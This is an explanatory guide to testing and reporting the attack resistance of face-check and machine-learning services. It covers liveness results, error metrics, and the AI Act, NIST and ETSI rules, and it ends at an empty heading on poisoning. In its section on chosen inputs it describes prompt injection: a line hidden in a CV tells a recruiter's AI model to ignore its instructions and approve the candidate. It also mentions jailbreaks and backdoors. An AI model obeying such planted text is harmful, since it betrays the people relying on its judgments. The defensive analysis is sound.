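# Reporting adversarial robustness tests of biometric and machine-learning services: attack types, test methods and results

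## What a robustness claim covers

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. It matters for any automated service that an attacker could profit from fooling, such as a bank's app that checks a new customer's face, a phone line that recognises callers by voice, or a chatbot with access to company email. Suppliers test these services by attacking them, or hire a laboratory to do it. They then report the results to customers and regulators, but often only one sentence about them reaches the public.

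Incode, a company that sells face-based identity checks, announced one such result as "900 attacks. Zero got through." The attacks were on its liveness detection software, which decides whether the camera is facing a live person or a photo, a screen or a mask. In the announcement, Incode says the laboratory's testing framework covers flat images, 3D masks, video replays and deepfakes, but not which of these made up the 900 attacks. It also gives no software version and doesn't report how often the software turned away honest users, although the headline includes "0% error".

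iBeta (2026), the Colorado laboratory that ran the test, supplied some of the missing facts in a short letter. Its testers used three attack species (a species is a class of attack items that share a production method, such as all masks made one way). They had cooperative subjects, who gave them high-quality images of their own faces to work from, and that makes the test harder to pass. For comparison, Idiap's *Attestation Letter SCBRT*, from a Swiss research institute in May 2025, covers a face-recognition product by the Norwegian company Mobai in much more detail.

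| Question | Incode's announcement | iBeta's letter on the same test | Idiap's letter on Mobai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attacks? | No breakdown of the 900 | Three species, without names | Twelve named species, from inkjet prints to paper masks |
| How many? | 900 | 150 per species on each of two phones, within 56 hours per species | 100 transactions per species, 1,200 in all, with up to five attempts in each |
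| Which version? | None | Version 1.0 of both phone apps, no version for the cloud software | Client 2.1.1, server 2.4.0 |
| Honest users rejected? | No figure | Figure only in the full report | 1 of 407 transactions (0.246%) |

The last row matters as much as the zero, because a detector that rejects everybody stops every attack. The share of attacks a detector misses (APCER) therefore means little without the share of honest people it turns away (BPCER). iProov (2026), another supplier of face checks, reported both figures, announcing that it had blocked every attempt in 40 days of laboratory testing with an honest-user error rate of 1.3%.

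To compare reported error rates, a reader needs to know how each was counted. The *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) from BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, reports that all 48 attempts to feed false images into a face-check product failed. One of the 50 honest presentations (2%) also failed. The laboratory also gives this rate as 0% "at user level", because the person got through on a retry. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a reader who sees only the 0% will be misled if they compare it with another product's per-presentation rate. Idiap's 0.246% already allows for retries, since each transaction could include up to five attempts.

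Test results soon go out of date as suppliers release new versions. FaceTec, the supplier whose product BixeLab tested, publishes a list of its outside tests that includes 0% results for version 6.6.0 in 2018 and version 6.9.11 in 2019. By the autumn of 2025, BixeLab was testing versions 9.7.76 and 9.7.83, so the older results apply to software that customers may no longer run. The missing version number for Incode's cloud software is a similar problem, because a supplier can change the software on its servers without changing the version number of the app on the phone.

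### From camera to decision

A biometric system recognises people by physical or behavioural traits, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The steps below follow *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and add attack detection.

1. A camera, microphone or fingerprint reader records the person. The recording is the biometric sample.
2. Attack detection software looks for signs of a photo, a screen, a mask or a substituted video. Some products do this on the phone and others on a server, and the step can also run alongside the later ones.
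3. Feature extraction turns the sample into a string of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about the person. The numbers look nothing like a face.
4. Comparison software sets these numbers against a reference, which comes from an earlier enrolment or from an identity document, and computes a score for how similar the two are.
5. The system checks the score against a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match.
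6. The system accepts the person if the score reaches the threshold and the attack detector has raised no alarm.

Two recordings of one person are never identical, so the score is only an estimate and the system will make two kinds of mistake. It makes a false match when it takes two different people for the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise the right person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that most customers score between 70 and 95 against their own reference, and that most strangers score below 50. A threshold of 60 accepts nearly every customer and the occasional lookalike. A threshold of 80 rejects the lookalikes, but it also rejects customers whose selfies were poorly lit.

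Designers usually prefer to keep false matches rare, because a rejected customer can try again or use another method. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The threshold must also stay fixed during a test. Otherwise a supplier could measure security at a strict setting and convenience at a lenient one, then advertise a pair of results that no single setting produced. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, let the supplier choose the threshold but require the same value for both measurements.

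The effect of a given false match rate depends on the number of comparisons. Verification compares one person with one reference to check a claimed identity, as a passport gate does. Identification compares one person with many references, such as everyone on a watchlist, to find out who the person is. Each extra reference adds another chance of a false match. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a stranger has a 0.01% chance of passing a single verification. Against a database of 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%, if the comparisons are independent and the threshold is the same.

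Laboratories measure false matches by comparing ordinary samples from different people, so none of these figures measures resistance to attackers. The standards call a person in such a comparison a zero-effort impostor, meaning someone who presents their own face without trying to imitate anyone else. Idiap made 15,466 comparisons of this kind, using samples from 20 people, and found no false matches. A mask of the victim, however, is meant to score well in the comparison. An algorithm that is better at recognising the victim may recognise the mask too, so attack detection has to catch it.

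NIST limits the role of biometrics in login partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Its target for false matches is one in 10,000, while it recommends that the whole system accept fewer than 7 in 100 impostor attacks in testing, a limit 700 times as high. A false match rate quoted in a brochure therefore does not measure how well a system resists masks.

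### How chosen inputs steer a model

The feature extractor in a modern face system is a machine-learning model, and so are spam filters, malware detectors and the software that reads road signs. Many of these are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. A developer collects examples labelled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers on those examples are as close to right as the algorithm can get them. The trained model then computes a score for every class from each new input, such as the pixel values of a photo, and chooses the class with the highest score. Training thus divides the set of all possible inputs into regions, each assigned to a class, with borders between them.

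Those borders do not run where a person would put them, so an attacker can look for a small change that carries an input across a border while a human still sees the same thing. An input altered by calculation so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks, describe two ways to find one. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute which changes move the score fastest. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers has to search through repeated queries, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The changes can also be made to physical objects. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that led a face-recognition system to identify the wearer as someone else.

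A language-model service, such as a chatbot or an assistant that sorts email, has a different weakness. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adds it to the text it has received. That text combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the service has fetched. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives an example of prompt injection in a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may follow it, because nothing inside the model separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's text. Users can also word a request to get past the model's safety training, which is known as a jailbreak.

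Prompt injection looks much like an older database problem, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep commands separate from data. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. On that view, a claim of 100% robustness is a reason for suspicion, whatever test it is based on.

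### Accidents, attacks and ordinary security

Poor lighting, a cheap microphone and a scratched lens also make these systems fail, and suppliers test for that. The usual name for this kind of robustness is simply "robustness", or "non-adversarial robustness". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ slightly from those the model was trained on.

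If a classifier gets one photo in 1,000 wrong under normal conditions, its operator can expect about one accidental error per 1,000 photos and plan for it. An attacker looks for a photo that the classifier gets wrong, and can then send it again and perhaps sell it to others. An average over ordinary inputs, however many were tested, therefore gives no upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a good result on noisy or badly lit images does not replace a test with attacks.

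The word "robustness" can obscure the difference between coping with faults and resisting attacks. Under the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient to errors and faults, and must also resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, including with adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act calls the first duty "robustness" and the second "cybersecurity", whereas machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A supplier who declares a product robust may therefore mean only that it copes with noise.

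Robustness is also separate from ordinary IT security. Someone who steals an administrator's password, or breaks into the server and changes "reject" to "accept", can defeat a face check without fooling any model. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) marks nine places in the biometric chain where an attacker can intervene, including the comparison score, the final decision and the database of references. The best-known international standard for testing attack detection covers only one of the nine, the presentation attack, which an attacker shows to the sensor. A newer European specification covers the injection attack, in which the attacker replaces the captured data after the sensor. The international standard explicitly excludes the security of the system as a whole (ISO, 2023), so a product can get a perfect score even if its server is easy to break into.

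The kind of evidence also differs. Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, and researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke. A supplier's evidence is therefore mostly a record of attacks that people have tried.

### Who tests and who relies on the result

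Four parties have a stake in that record. The supplier builds the product, sets its threshold and usually commissions the test. The laboratory attacks the product and records the results. The buyer, perhaps a bank or a government agency, must decide whether those results apply to its own customers and attackers, usually without having seen the test. Regulators set duties for buyers and suppliers, and they too mostly see documents rather than the tests themselves.

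The supplier has more influence over the test than the word "independent" suggests. Idiap worked under contract with Mobai and agreed the number and level of attack species with the company. This is normal and no sign of bad faith, but the choice of attacks needs as much scrutiny as the score. Outside checks help to some extent. An accreditation body can confirm that a laboratory is competent, but only in a particular kind of test. BixeLab holds a US accreditation, for example, but notes in its letter that the scheme does not cover the injection test it had just run. The FIDO Alliance splits the roles further, so that an accredited laboratory does the testing and the alliance decides on the certificate. The supplier provides the target of evaluation (the exact product and configuration under test), which must include everything from capture to decision under the alliance's rules.

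A usable report has to include the types of attack, the test method and the results. ISO's standard covers all three in one document. Without the attack types, the 0% in Idiap's letter would suggest immunity. With them, a reader can see that the testers used prints, screens and paper masks that take at most three days to make, and no silicone masks. A reader also needs the method to know that the 1,200 attack transactions contained 4,583 separate attempts.

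The letter also records what Mobai claimed before testing, which was far more modest than the results. For photos printed on glossy paper with an inkjet printer, the company claimed that its detector would miss no more than 10% of attacks and reject no more than 15% of honest users. The laboratory confirmed those limits. Mobai did not claim 0%, so a buyer who writes that figure into a contract is going beyond the company's claim.

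## What laws, standards and buyers require suppliers to document

Idiap tested Mobai's product against limits that Mobai had proposed. Whether a supplier must test against any limits, even its own, depends on the rules for its kind of service. The main rules come from the EU's AI Act, NIST in the United States and ETSI, a European standards body. They differ most in how they set numerical limits. The US rules set a maximum share of successful impostor attacks, while the European ones mostly let suppliers choose their own targets and then show that they met them.

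### Which biometric systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's testing and documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems and fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Three are biometric: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. The list expressly excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so a face check that compares a bank customer's selfie with a passport photo is not high-risk under this heading.

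The lawmakers exempted one-to-one verification because, according to the Act's preamble, they expected it to have a minor impact on people's rights compared with identification, which can process the faces of many people who take no active part in it. That reasoning concerns surveillance more than fraud. The exemption doesn't depend on how easy the check is to fool, even though someone whom a fraudster impersonates with a mask may lose a great deal of money.

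The Act and the identity business use the word "remote" differently. In the Act, it describes identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, as when a camera system searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist. In the identity business, "remote identity proofing" means that customers prove who they are from home, usually with a phone. Because they take an active part, the usual selfie check falls outside the Act's category.

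### What Article 15 and Annex IV ask for

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but doesn't give an error rate. It names several kinds of attack: tampering with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), using adversarial examples, extracting confidential information, and exploiting flaws in the model. The provider needs measures against these "where appropriate", so what a given system needs is open to dispute.

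Providers must put the evidence in technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. It must include the testing procedures and test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Buyers receive the instructions for use, which must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect and the known circumstances that could lower it. Providers also have to put these instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for police and migration systems. Since police and migration authorities are the most likely users of remote identification, much of the relevant information will probably stay out of public view.

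The provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own compliance with the Act if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal for this purpose. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. This assessor examines the provider's file and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. The Act doesn't require a separate laboratory to carry out the attacks in every case.

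None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect six days before that date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the delay as the amendment's most consequential change. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the earlier date applies to the biometric uses in Annex III. A supplier that advertises compliance with Article 15 in December 2026 is describing preparation for a duty that no authority can yet enforce.

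### The draft standard for attacks on AI systems

The standard that would detail Article 15's cybersecurity requirements is also unfinished. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC released a draft, prEN 18282 *Artificial intelligence*, for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Even after publication, the EU would have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before providers could rely on it for a presumption that their systems meet the Act.

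The draft's clause on adversarial testing sets requirements for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker), and the events in a system's life that call for new tests. The documentation clause covers threats, vulnerabilities, risks, countermeasures and tests. A supplier can already use these headings as a checklist, since a good robustness report needs nearly all of them. The draft also covers language models and defines prompt injection, whether the user types the hostile instructions or a document contains them.

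A biometric supplier could follow CEN-CENELEC's draft fairly closely and still report little about masks or injected video, because its definitions fit these attacks poorly. In the draft, an adversarial example includes "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", which hardly describes a silicone mask. A mask fits better under model evasion, a broader term for attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Injection attacks are harder to place because bypassing a camera is partly a matter of conventional IT security, which the draft leaves to other standards.

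The standard doesn't guarantee that the measures will stop every attack. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, it allows the provider to use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. These justifications show where the provider departed from the standard, so they are worth reading early for anyone with access to the documentation.

### NIST's limits for identity checks

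The *Digital Identity Guidelines* are for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. Other organisations can also adopt the guidelines. One volume, SP 800-63A-4, covers identity proofing, in which a service first establishes who somebody is. Another, SP 800-63B-4, covers later logins.

For identity proofing, NIST requires independent bodies, such as accredited laboratories or research institutions, to test both the recognition and the attack detection algorithms "periodically", but sets no interval. It recommends that companies also run internal tests on the same schedule as their software supplier's updates. In addition to laboratory testing, the company must assess the technology in conditions "substantially similar" to those of the real service, including the expected users and their likely devices. Tests on two phones, like those in iBeta's letter, would leave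 many customers' devices untested.

The limit on false matches is the same as for logins, but the limit on false non-matches is stricter, at 1%. NIST also requires that no demographic group fare more than 25% worse than the population as a whole. If a system fails to recognise 0.6% of genuine applicants overall, it may fail to recognise at most 0.75% of those in any one group.

NIST requires services that collect biometrics remotely to have presentation attack detection, tested under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing attacks shown to a sensor. For identity proofing, the system must accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks. For logins, NIST only recommends that limit. NIST doesn't specify the types of attack to test or the attacker's skill, so a buyer can't tell from the 7% limit alone whether the testers used paper photos or custom masks. It also sets no limit on the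 share of honest users the attack detector may reject.

Companies must publish the results of their biometric performance and operational tests. A summary is enough if it shows performance on NIST's metrics and across demographic groups. It is less clear whether this duty covers attack tests, because the publication rule refers to "biometric algorithm performance" and the attack limit appears in a separate list. Publishing the attack results as well would make a supplier more credible.

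The rules on injection are looser, although NIST considers all types of remote identity proofing vulnerable to it in some way. Companies must use technical controls to check that images come from a genuine sensor. For example, they can look for a virtual camera, which is software that passes off a file as live video. They must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery and test the analysis software on both forgeries and genuine images. The rules set no maximum error rate and name no test standard. Companies must record which kinds of forgery they tested and what share the software missed. They only have to give these results to relying parties (the organisations that depend on the identity check) on request.

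Impostors can also use forged identity documents. Automated document checks are allowed to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones, and the company must publish its test results for these checks. An impostor who can't imitate the victim's face might therefore try a forged document with the victim's name and the impostor's own photo. The face comparison would then correctly find a match, so a report on the face check alone would not cover this attack.

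### Repeated attempts and older certificates

NIST prohibits voice comparison for logins and allows other biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security key. It requires attack detection for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. A system may allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has adequate attack detection. After that, users must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and biometric login must stop after 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection.

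These retry limits matter because the 7% figure is for single attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will often fail again, and an attacker at login would also need the victim's phone or key. Even so, a supplier who reports a rate per attempt should also report how many attempts the system allows.

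An outside certificate can help a buyer if it covers the current rules. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turns the US guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, Kantara published its criteria for the new identity-proofing volume in March 2026 and those for logins later. Companies certified against the previous revision can wait to switch until their next assessment, which takes place every three years. The current revision introduced the requirements for detecting injection attacks, so a valid certificate may not cover them. Buyers should ask which revision the assessor used.

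### Europe's deadline for laboratory tests

Europe's most specific testing rules for face checks come from outside the AI Act. ETSI's specification TS 119 461, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), covers identity proofing for trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. It has two levels, Baseline and Extended. The provider's risk assessment must consider attackers with at least moderate attack potential for Baseline, and attackers with high attack potential for Extended. Attack potential is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access that an attack requires.

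These levels apply to the whole service. Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*, a guide by a biometrics supplier, notes that adding another biometric check won't by itself bring a service to the Extended level. The level also depends on staff procedures and the handling of exceptions. A supplier of face-check software can therefore contribute evidence, but the software's test certificate doesn't determine the level of a customer's service.

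ETSI requires an accredited laboratory to test two defences before the end of 2026 and at least every second year after that:

- For injection attacks, the laboratory follows CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for such tests. Baseline services need a test at its "Substantial" level and Extended services one at its "High" level.
- For presentation attacks, the laboratory follows ISO/IEC 19989-3, a method for security evaluations.

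LSTI's *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, a guide by a French certification body, advises providers to use attack detection that complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3. ETSI requires both systematic testing under that standard and the laboratory evaluation under ISO/IEC 19989-3, so a letter that mentions only ISO/IEC 30107-3 is incomplete evidence.

ETSI sets no maximum for missed attacks because rapid technical progress can change what counts as best practice. Providers set their own goals for the rates of missed attacks (APCER) and of honest users turned away (BPCER) in a practice statement, which describes how they run the service. These goals must at least match "industry best practice", and providers must revise them as threats change. Test results must meet the APCER goal, but meeting the BPCER goal is only a recommendation, so a provider could reject far more honest users than it planned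 and still comply. The requirements for face capture do not require the laboratory's results to be published, so a buyer has to ask for them along with the practice statement.

ETSI's specification TS 119 461 sets the deadline: providers who claim to comply with it need the laboratory tests by the end of 2026. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) links the deadline to eIDAS, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services. QTSPs are qualified trust service providers, which operate under state supervision and whose certificates have special legal standing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the specification the reference standard for identity checks by these providers, but only from 19 August 2027, nearly eight months after the deadline.

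The European Commission also added a requirement that an accredited laboratory or national authority test the checks on physical identity documents by 19 August 2027, and then every two years. For fully automated identity checks, it requires the provider's target error rates to be no higher than those for checks that combine software with human review.

The document check needs testing as well as the face check. In a joint paper on remote identity proofing for the EU's digital identity wallet, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, map the points where an attacker can intervene. The attacker may present a false face or document to the camera, inject a video of either one, or inject false data in place of what the phone reads from the document's chip. A report that covers only injected video of faces would leave out injected video of documents and injected chip data.

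### Germany's catalogues for AI services

In 2021, Germany's BSI published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) for cloud services based on machine learning. It covers services that rules for identity checks don't, such as an online service that sorts insurance claims. Its use is voluntary unless a customer makes it a condition of purchase. Under the security and robustness criteria, the provider first monitors new attacks on machine learning and assesses how exposed its service is. It then tests the model and the training process against suitable attacks, introduces countermeasures and deals with the residual risk.

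An independent auditor examines whether the provider did all this and writes a report that the provider can show to customers. Unlike a laboratory running a test, the auditor doesn't have to attack the model again to confirm that the provider tested it. AIC4 best suits a buyer who wants assurance that somebody keeps looking for new attacks. The buyer needs the provider's own test results to learn how often those attacks worked. In 2025 the BSI added a catalogue of test criteria for AI systems in finance. Like AIC4, the catalogue isn't a law, but a bank could write its criteria into a contract.

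### Where a process is enough

Most of these rules don't require a supplier to reach a fixed level of resistance to attack. Under the AI Act, a provider argues that its level is appropriate. A trust service measures itself against its own goals, and an AIC4 auditor checks for a working process. The clearest exception is NIST's 7% limit on the share of impostor attacks that succeed, but NIST sets no such limit for injection attacks.

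There is a reasonable case for leaving out the number, because a fixed limit can become outdated and rewards suppliers for choosing easy attacks. The 7% limit has this weakness, since it comes without a list of attacks. ETSI specifies the strength of the attacker and the kind of laboratory, but lets the provider set the target for missed attacks. A buyer can close both gaps with a contract that names the attacks, the tester and the product version, and sets limits for missed attacks and rejected customers.

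| | AI Act, Article 15 and Annex IV | NIST, identity proofing | NIST, login | ETSI TS 119 461 | AIC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Identity services for US federal agencies; others by choice | Login services for US federal agencies; others by choice | Services that claim compliance; reference standard for qualified trust services from August 2027 | Cloud providers that choose it or whose customers demand it |
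| Attacks named | Poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Presentation, injection, forged media and documents | Presentation and injection | Presentation, injection, deepfakes and false documents | Attacks on the model and its training |
| Evidence | Signed test reports, metrics and countermeasures | Laboratory and operational tests; miss rates for forged media | Tests of matching and, as a recommendation, of attack detection | Laboratory evaluations, the provider's own goals and regular tests | Audit report on the provider's process |
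| Independent tester | Notified body in some cases | Yes, for recognition and attack detection | Not expressly required | Yes, an accredited laboratory every second year | Independent auditor, who need not repeat the attacks |
| Publication | Instructions for use, with exceptions; no test reports | Performance results; forgery miss rates only on request | No duty in the biometric rules | No duty in the face-capture rules | No duty |
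| Limit on successful attacks | None | Under 7% for presentation attacks; none for injection | Under 7% recommended for presentation attacks; none for injection | The provider's own goal for presentation attacks | None |

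## Defining the system, the attacker and the attacks

Suppose a bank lets people open an account from home by photographing a passport and taking a selfie, and wants to advertise the check as "resistant to deepfakes". Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the version of the software, how much effort an attacker may put in, or what counts as a deepfake, which suppliers define differently. The bank has to settle all this before testing starts. Otherwise it could see the results first and then choose the definitions that make them look good.

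### Fixing the target of evaluation

The target of evaluation for an identity check includes the phone app, the server software, the models they use and the settings they run with. Persona (2026), a supplier of identity checks, announced in November that it had reached the High level of CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for injection tests. The evaluation covered its Android SDK, a software kit that businesses build into their own apps. A bank whose customers also use iPhones or web browsers needs separate evidence for those.

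The bank's check has two thresholds, one for the face match and one for the attack detector's alarm. If the supplier lets customers adjust them, a test at the default settings is poor evidence of how well the check resists attacks at a bank that has loosened them to reject fewer people.

If the software refers doubtful applications to staff, the testers must decide whether to count a referred attack as stopped. Counting it as stopped assumes that the staff will recognise the fake. Checking that assumption requires including the staff in the test without telling them which applications are attacks. The testers should also record the retry limit and whether a rejected applicant can start again with a new email address. Some banks might send people who fail the selfie check to a video call, so an attacker may fail on purpose to reach it.

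Either the supplier should leave the server software unchanged during the test, or the laboratory should log every change. If the supplier retrains its detector on the attacks as they arrive, the laboratory will be testing a different system as the test goes on.

### What a threat model has to settle

A threat model specifies which attacker a claim is about. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If somebody fools the bank's check with an elaborate video, the bank can reply that its claim never covered videos that good. A critic can always point out that the check fails against someone who bribes the administrator. Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. When testing a service, it helps to split capabilities into access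 and budget, because a laboratory can vary them separately.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. Someone who wants to empty a victim's account has to impersonate that victim, while someone on a watchlist only has to avoid recognition. A stricter matching threshold makes impersonation harder but avoiding recognition easier. In other services, the attacker may be satisfied with any error, or may want to extract data, such as details of the model or of the people in its training set. Vassilev and colleagues add attacks on availability, which make a service slow or useless for other users.

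An attacker's knowledge of the model falls into three broad levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as ordinary users. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case.

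Carlini and colleagues argue that a supplier should assume attackers know how its detector works, as cryptographers have long assumed about their own systems. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A face check that asks the user to turn their head in a random direction meets both conditions, since it picks a new direction each time. A detector that secretly looks for reflections in the eyes fails the first condition, because the supplier would need a new detector once attackers learned what it looks for.

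Access means the places where the attacker can intervene: the sensor, the data stream behind it, the query interface or the training data. It depends heavily on the setting. At a passport gate, the border agency owns the camera and an officer may be standing next to it. In a selfie check, the attacker owns the phone, can alter the app and has plenty of time. For query access, the threat model should also state what the system returns. If an app displays "face match 83%", attackers can see whether each change has brought them closer to a match. They learn much less from a bare "rejected".

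### Budgets for changes, queries, time and money

The usual limit on adversarial examples is a perturbation budget. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two and ε is the largest difference allowed. D is often the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, the attacker may raise or lower every pixel value in a photo by up to 8.

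This turns robustness into a definite quantity. Carlini and colleagues define it, in one common version, as

average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within the budget ]

Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred samples, but the maximum is harder to estimate because nobody can try every permitted change. The true worst case may be worse than any the testers find, so they need attacks designed for the particular defence (adaptive attacks).

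Many real attackers are not limited to small changes to pixels, as Carlini and colleagues concede. Malware writers can change as much of a program as they like, provided it still does its damage. A silicone mask has no sensible ε, so the budget for masks and injected videos is better stated in days of work, skill and money, as in an attack-potential score. A query budget is the number of attempts or requests allowed. The report should state whether that limit applies to each account or to the attacker, who may open many accounts.

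An attack that exceeds the stated budget doesn't refute a robustness claim, so a supplier can protect almost any claim by setting a small enough budget. Buyers should compare the budget with what a fraudster stands to gain. If a new account comes with €10,000 of credit, a bank learns very little from a test that limited the attacker to €200 of equipment.

### Building the list of attacks

Two existing catalogues give a good starting list. Carta lists nine points of attack along the data's path through a finished biometric system. An attacker can present something false to the sensor, inject data after the sensor, override the signal processor that extracts the features, or modify the features on their way to the comparison. They can also override the comparison software, modify the score or override the decision. Finally, they can tamper with the database of references or with a single reference.

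The seven attack points other than presentation and injection mostly call for ordinary security work, such as a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. A robustness report should name the document that covers these points, or say that none does. If the matching runs on the customer's own phone, the attacker controls several of these points from the start.

The nine points describe a system already in use, so they leave out training. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers it. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, with separate branches for predictive models and for generative ones such as chatbots. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to conventional cybersecurity. The table combines the nine points with the taxonomy.

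| Attack family | What the attacker needs | Services at risk | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A likeness or recording of the victim, and access to the sensor | Face, voice and fingerprint recognition | Laboratory trials with named attack species |
| Injection attack | Control of the phone, browser or connection | Remote identity checks | Laboratory trials of ways to replace the captured data |
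| Morphed enrolment photo | An accomplice who applies for the document | Passport offices, borders, and banks that rely on passports | Detection trials on morphed and genuine photos |
| Digital adversarial example | A way to submit files, plus queries or a copy of the model | Malware filters, content filters, face checks open to injection | Calculated attacks within a stated budget |
| Physical adversarial example | A model to calculate on, and an object that still works on camera | Cameras that recognise faces or road signs | Repeated trials at different angles and in different light |
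| Poisoning or backdoor | Influence over the training data, the training or the model file | Any trained model, especially one that learns from its users | Data provenance checks and trigger search |
| Model or template extraction | Many queries, or a stolen file | Paid prediction services, stores of biometric references | Extraction trial with a query limit |
| Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of the model | Chatbots and assistants that read emails or documents | Hostile prompts and planted documents |

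### Morphed passport photos

A morph blends the faces of two people into one photo that resembles both. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* explains that one person can apply for a passport with a morph and later let the other use the document. The bank's selfie check then compares the second person with the photo in a genuine passport and may find a match. The selfie is genuine too, so neither a presentation test nor an injection test would reveal the problem.

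Detection software either examines the suspect photo alone or compares it with another photo of the person, such as one taken live at the counter. NIST tests both kinds, and its *FATE MORPH* programme now has a track for demorphing, which tries to recover the original faces from the blend. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (May 2026), one of the leading two-photo detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in a hundred. New types of morph remain difficult for single-photo detectors.

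At those rates, most flagged photos would be genuine if morphs were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passport applications contain a morph. The detector would catch 72 of them and also flag 999 honest applicants, so only about one flagged photo in 15 would be a morph. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running such software behind the scenes at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), which NIST wrote for places such as passport offices and border crossings, also discusses what staff should do with a flagged photo.

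A report on morph detection should include the morphing methods used, whether the detector had a second photo to compare, and both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A bank that doesn't test for morphs can still disclose that, along with which countries' passports it accepts.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

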